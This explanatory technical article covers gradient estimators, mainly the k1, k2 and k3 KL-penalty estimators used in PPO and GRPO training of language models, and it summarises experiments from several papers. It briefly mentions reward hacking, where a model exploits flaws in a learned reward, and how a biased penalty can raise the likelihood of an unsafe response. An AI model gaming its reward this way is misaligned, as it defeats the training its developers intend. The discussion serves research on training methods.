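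The other versions choose actions by planning. At each step, the agent samples many action sequences in the model. Among those with a predicted cost below the limit, it selects the ones with the highest predicted reward, or with the best balance of reward and cost, and samples new sequences around them. If too few sequences appear safe, it selects those with the lowest predicted cost instead. After several rounds, it carries out the first action of a final sequence. This search compares whole trajectories and needs no slope, so it can handle a cost that jumps. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on a range of Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but the planning versions choose their actions through this search rather than through either gradient estimator.

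## The KL penalty in language-model training

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It draws each token from a discrete vocabulary, which rules out the pathwise estimator in its basic form. The reward is often discontinuous too. For example, it may be 1 if a program finds the right answer at the end of the response and 0 otherwise. Developers therefore train these models with score-function gradients. PPO does this with a learned baseline. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a popular alternative, samples several responses to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline.

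Many of these methods also penalise drift from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The objective is

J(θ) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

Here y is a response drawn from the policy π, r is its reward, π_ref is the reference model and β is a fixed weight. The divergence in this objective measures the policy's total drift from the reference model, whereas REPPO used it to limit each update. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) says the penalty is meant to keep the language from degrading, stop the model from exploiting flaws in a learned reward, and preserve its earlier abilities.

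### A soft limit on drift

The weight β acts like a multiplier λ that never changes, and there is no limit *d* for the policy to meet. The best policy is

π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the best policy makes the better response 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β = 0.1, the ratio is about 22,000. Some developers periodically replace the reference with the latest model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training to the optimum k times, with a new reference each time, reaches the same policy as training to the optimum once with β/k.

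The penalty is also an average, so it can stay small even when the probability of a rare behaviour changes greatly. If a model's probability of giving one harmful response rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and its other responses keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence is only about 0.06. With β = 0.05, the penalty is 0.003 units of reward. If the reference model already gives a harmful response often, that response adds nothing to the penalty as long as its probability stays the same.

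### k1, k2 and k3

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so developers estimate the divergence from samples. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared the usual estimator with two alternatives. With δ = π_ref(y)/π(y), the three are

k1 = −log δ

k2 = ½(log δ)²

k3 = δ − 1 − log δ

The average of k1 is the KL divergence by definition, but individual values can be negative and noisy. k2 is never negative and is less noisy when the two models are close, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1, which leaves the average unchanged because δ averages 1 under the policy. k3 is also never negative and is usually less noisy than k1.

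These are properties of the estimated value, but training requires a gradient. A developer can put the estimate k in the reward or in the loss, which is the function that training minimises. If k is in the reward, the algorithm subtracts βk as a plain number and multiplies the result by the score. If k is in the loss, the algorithm adds βk and differentiates it.

### The dropped score term

The policy affects the average of k in two ways, so the full gradient has two parts:

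∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π(y)]

The gradient of the KL penalty has two parts. The first is the change in the KL estimate's value for a given response. The second, the score term, comes from the change in how often the model writes each response. Automatic differentiation treats sampled tokens as fixed data, so it produces only the first part when the estimate is in the loss. Putting the estimate in the reward instead produces only the score term.

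In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) call the first part the path-wise derivative. Unlike the pathwise estimator, it keeps the sample fixed when θ changes. This omission resembles the missing boundary term of the vehicle's cost.

For k1, the first part averages zero because the average score is zero. The second part is therefore the whole gradient of the KL divergence:

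∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y)]

This is the intended gradient. If the samples come from the current policy, the three estimators have these average gradients in the loss:

- For k1, ∇k1 = ∇log π(y), which averages 0. The penalty has no effect on average, whatever the value of β.
- For k2, ∇k2 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ∇log π(y), which averages the intended gradient, although k2 itself is biased.
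- For k3, ∇k3 = (1 − δ)∇log π(y). The 1 contributes nothing on average. Weighting by δ turns an average over the policy into one over the reference, which leaves −E_ref[∇log π(y)]. This is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence with the two models reversed.

Tang and Munos point out that the effect of k3 is accidental. The whole penalty comes from δ − 1, a term that Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying this term by any constant leaves the average of k3 correct but multiplies its average gradient by that constant.

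### A two-token example

Suppose a model answers with one token, A or B, and a single parameter z, the logit, sets A's probability to 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the reference is (0.5, 0.5). The score is 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B. The last three columns give each sample's gradient with the estimator in the loss:

| Token | Probability | δ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
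| A | 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.1 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| B | 0.1 | 5 | −0.9 | 1.448 | 3.6 |
| Average | | | 0 | 0.198 | 0.400 |

The intended gradient is 0.9 × 0.1 × log 9 = 0.198. Because it is positive, the penalty lowers z and moves the policy back towards the reference. k2 does this with the right strength and k3 with about twice that. k1 adds only noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3 per sample, and a larger β increases the noise.

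Placing k3 in the reward is even worse. It produces only the score term, 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference.

If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, then with β = 1 the trained policy picks A 73% of the time under the intended penalty and 71% of the time with k3 in the loss. With β = 0.1, it picks B 0.005% of the time under the intended penalty and 4.8% of the time with k3. If B is an unsafe answer that correctly receives the lower reward, using k3 at this β makes the policy about 1,000 times as likely to give it.

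But k3 can also penalize a policy too little. As RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, the intended divergence penalizes a policy for putting probability where the reference would not. The reversed one mainly penalizes it for removing probability where the reference has some. For the harmful response that became 1,000 times as likely, the intended divergence is 0.06 and the reversed one is 0.01. k3 therefore tends to preserve old behaviours, good or bad, and penalizes new ones less.

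The average gradient of k3 can also be misleading, because much of it may come from rare samples. If the policy picks A 99.9% of the time, k3's average gradient is 0.499 and k2's is 0.007. But about 90% of batches of 100 contain no B, and on those batches k3's gradient is 0.0005, slightly less than k2's. When a batch contains one B, k3's gradient is about 5. This is the same empirical bias as on the steep ramp. Consistent with this, *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes k3 as weak on responses that the policy has made more likely and explosive on those it has made much less likely.

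### Whole responses and old samples

The derivations so far treat a response as a single action. In practice, most code calculates the estimate for each token and adds up the results. Differentiating k2 token by token then misses part of the gradient, because an early token affects the later ones. A first word in French, for example, changes the divergence at every later position. Tang and Munos give the full gradient as

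E[Σₜ (Σ_{s≥t} log ρ_s) ∇log π(yₜ | y_{<t})]

where ρ_s is the policy's probability for token s divided by the reference's. k1 in the reward produces this gradient if each token's score multiplies all the penalties from that token onward. Liu and colleagues prove that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same average gradient, but their proof treats the whole response as one action and does not cover a sum of separate token losses.

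Another problem arises when an older policy, π_old, generated the samples. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a correction that multiplies k3 by w = π/π_old. Differentiating the product gives

∇(w k3) = w(∇k3 + k3 ∇log π)

so the ratio restores the missing score term as well as correcting for the old samples. It does this even when the two policies are identical and w equals 1. In the two-token example, the sum is 0.400 − 0.202 = 0.198. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, study which weights the different forms of KL penalty need with old samples.

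### What widely used algorithms do

Liu and colleagues describe how several well-known methods handle the penalty, and the DeepSeek report adds a newer one:

| Method | KL penalty |
|---|---|
| PPO with human feedback | k1 in the reward |
| GRPO, including DeepSeek-R1 | k3 in the loss |
| ProRL | k2 in the loss, with regular resets of the reference |
| DAPO | none |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | k3 in the loss, multiplied by w |

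The uncorrected k3 remains common. *What Broke & Why* (November 2026), a collection of practical lessons, states that nearly every GRPO implementation puts it in the loss. It recommends using k1 in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected k3. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes another fix, an estimator that has the value of k3 but the gradient of k2.

Some newer methods avoid the problem by measuring the divergence from the model that generated the data to the model in training. The samples then come from a fixed distribution, so there is no score term to drop. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the example of StableReinforce, which uses k1 by default. In *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, Zhang (2026) uses a divergence in this direction within a regression method for training on old samples, and proves that the gradient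 stays unbiased when the divergence is estimated from independent draws.

### What models learn under each estimator

Tang and Munos first tested the estimators on a bandit with 100 arms, using four samples per update. When they tried to reduce only the KL divergence, k1 in the loss increased it, probably because noise moved the policy at random. k3 reduced it, but more slowly than the intended gradient. When they added a reward, k3 moved the policy toward the optimum for the reversed divergence. Larger batches brought the policy closer to that optimum, not to the intended one.

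With language models, the difference depended on how far the policy was from the reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. With β = 0.001, k3 in the loss and the intended gradient gave similar rewards for the same amount of drift. k1 in the loss gave the least reward for a given amount of drift. Tang and Munos suggest that the two directions of the divergence are nearly equal when drift is small.

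They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence between them, which started out large. The intended gradient steadily reduced the divergence even when applied token by token, while k3 barely reduced it. Gradients for whole responses reduced it faster, especially with a baseline or with earlier penalties left out.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on about 7,300 mathematics problems with β = 0.5. Training with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from training with no penalty. Both k2 and k3 in the loss restrained the model, but k2 kept its probabilities closer to the reference and made rewards and response lengths less variable.

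The most extensive comparison is by Shah and colleagues, who trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with four values of β from 0.05 to 1:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | intended | stable |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | intended minus reversed | partial or complete collapse at every β |
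| k3 in the loss | reversed, token by token | stable |

They attribute the collapse to bias and noise. The wrong sign in the two-token example suggests a more specific cause, since a penalty that pushes a model away from its reference would do more harm the further the model drifts.

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave higher accuracy. With β = 0.05, its average relative advantage for Qwen was 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions, which were not part of the training. For Llama, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on science (3.7%). Shah and colleagues also tested Qwen with the same estimator in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient. With β = 0.1, k1 and k3 used this way each beat k3 in the loss alone.

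These gains do not show that the intended gradient limits drift better. At the same β, the two gradients can have quite different strengths, and a larger β generally lowered accuracy. k3 in the loss also kept the reversed divergence lower, so it may have lowered accuracy partly by restricting the model's drift more. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing rewards at equal drift, and found little difference on mathematics. On a code-reasoning task with Qwen3-4B, Shah and colleagues got the best results with no penalty.

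The evidence on diversity also conflicts. Shah and colleagues found lower entropy, meaning less varied output, with k1 in the reward than with k3 in the loss. Liu and colleagues found slightly higher entropy with k2 in the loss than with k3, although k2 in the loss should act much like k1 in the reward. The two groups used different models and values of β.

Training can be stable even when the gradient is biased. Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a number puzzle, with samples from policies that were several updates old. Training was unstable without a KL penalty but stable with either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, although both give biased gradients with old samples.

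Treating the whole response as one action makes k3 much riskier, because δ is then a product over all the tokens. If the reference gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the policy does, δ is about 17,000. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. On Sudoku puzzles, reward rose steadily with k2, rose at first and then collapsed to zero with k1, and stayed low with k3. *Towards Transparent RAG* (2025) also reports more stable training and better results after replacing k3 with k2 in GRPO, for a model that answers questions from retrieved documents.

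These experiments measured task performance, drift or stability, but none counted unsafe responses, so the estimator's effect on safety is still only inferred from the gradients.

### The value-gradient hypothesis

GRPO can train models without a critic, even when long responses receive a single reward at the end. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* proposes that GRPO's updates carry information similar to a value gradient, which is the derivative of expected future reward with respect to the model's internal state. If so, score-function training of language models would resemble pathwise training more than one would expect from its formula.

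The argument begins with an idealised model in which each action is continuous and equals a mean plus noise from a fixed distribution, and the reward and all the steps are differentiable. In this model, the score-function and pathwise updates have the same average, as they do with a smooth critic. The pathwise calculation works backwards through the response, and the quantity it passes from step to step is, on average, the value gradient.

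Discrete tokens break this chain. But in a transformer, the usual architecture for language models, later positions also read earlier internal states directly through a mechanism called attention. Differentiation can follow this second route. The paper bounds the missing part at each step by

C √(H/log|V|)

where H is the entropy of the next-token distribution, |V| is the vocabulary size and C depends on the model. The bound is small when the model is nearly certain of its next token. It is much looser when the model is undecided, for example between refusing a request and complying, which is where the choice of token may matter most.

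The hypothesis also predicts which models will gain most from reinforcement learning. The gain should be proportional to the strength of the usable value-gradient signal multiplied by the "reachable headroom", which measures how much better the model's best responses are than its average one. Headroom is low if the model already succeeds almost every time or never produces a good response.

This was tested on 20 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, saved every 50,000 steps of its original training. Each prompt contained a label from A to D that the model had to copy, and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct label. After 10 to 30 GRPO updates, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual gains was about 0.60. A score that combined the predicted gain with the reward before training had a correlation of 0.73 with the final reward, but the final reward depends on the starting one.

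The paper describes its set-up as controlled and partly toy-like. The reward is a smooth function of the model's outputs, so its gradient can be calculated exactly, whereas a program that marks a sampled answer right or wrong provides no gradient. The answer is a single token, so the test provides little evidence about long responses. A stronger test would use sampled text with 0/1 rewards and compare the GRPO updates with value gradients estimated by changing individual tokens and regenerating the rest of the response.
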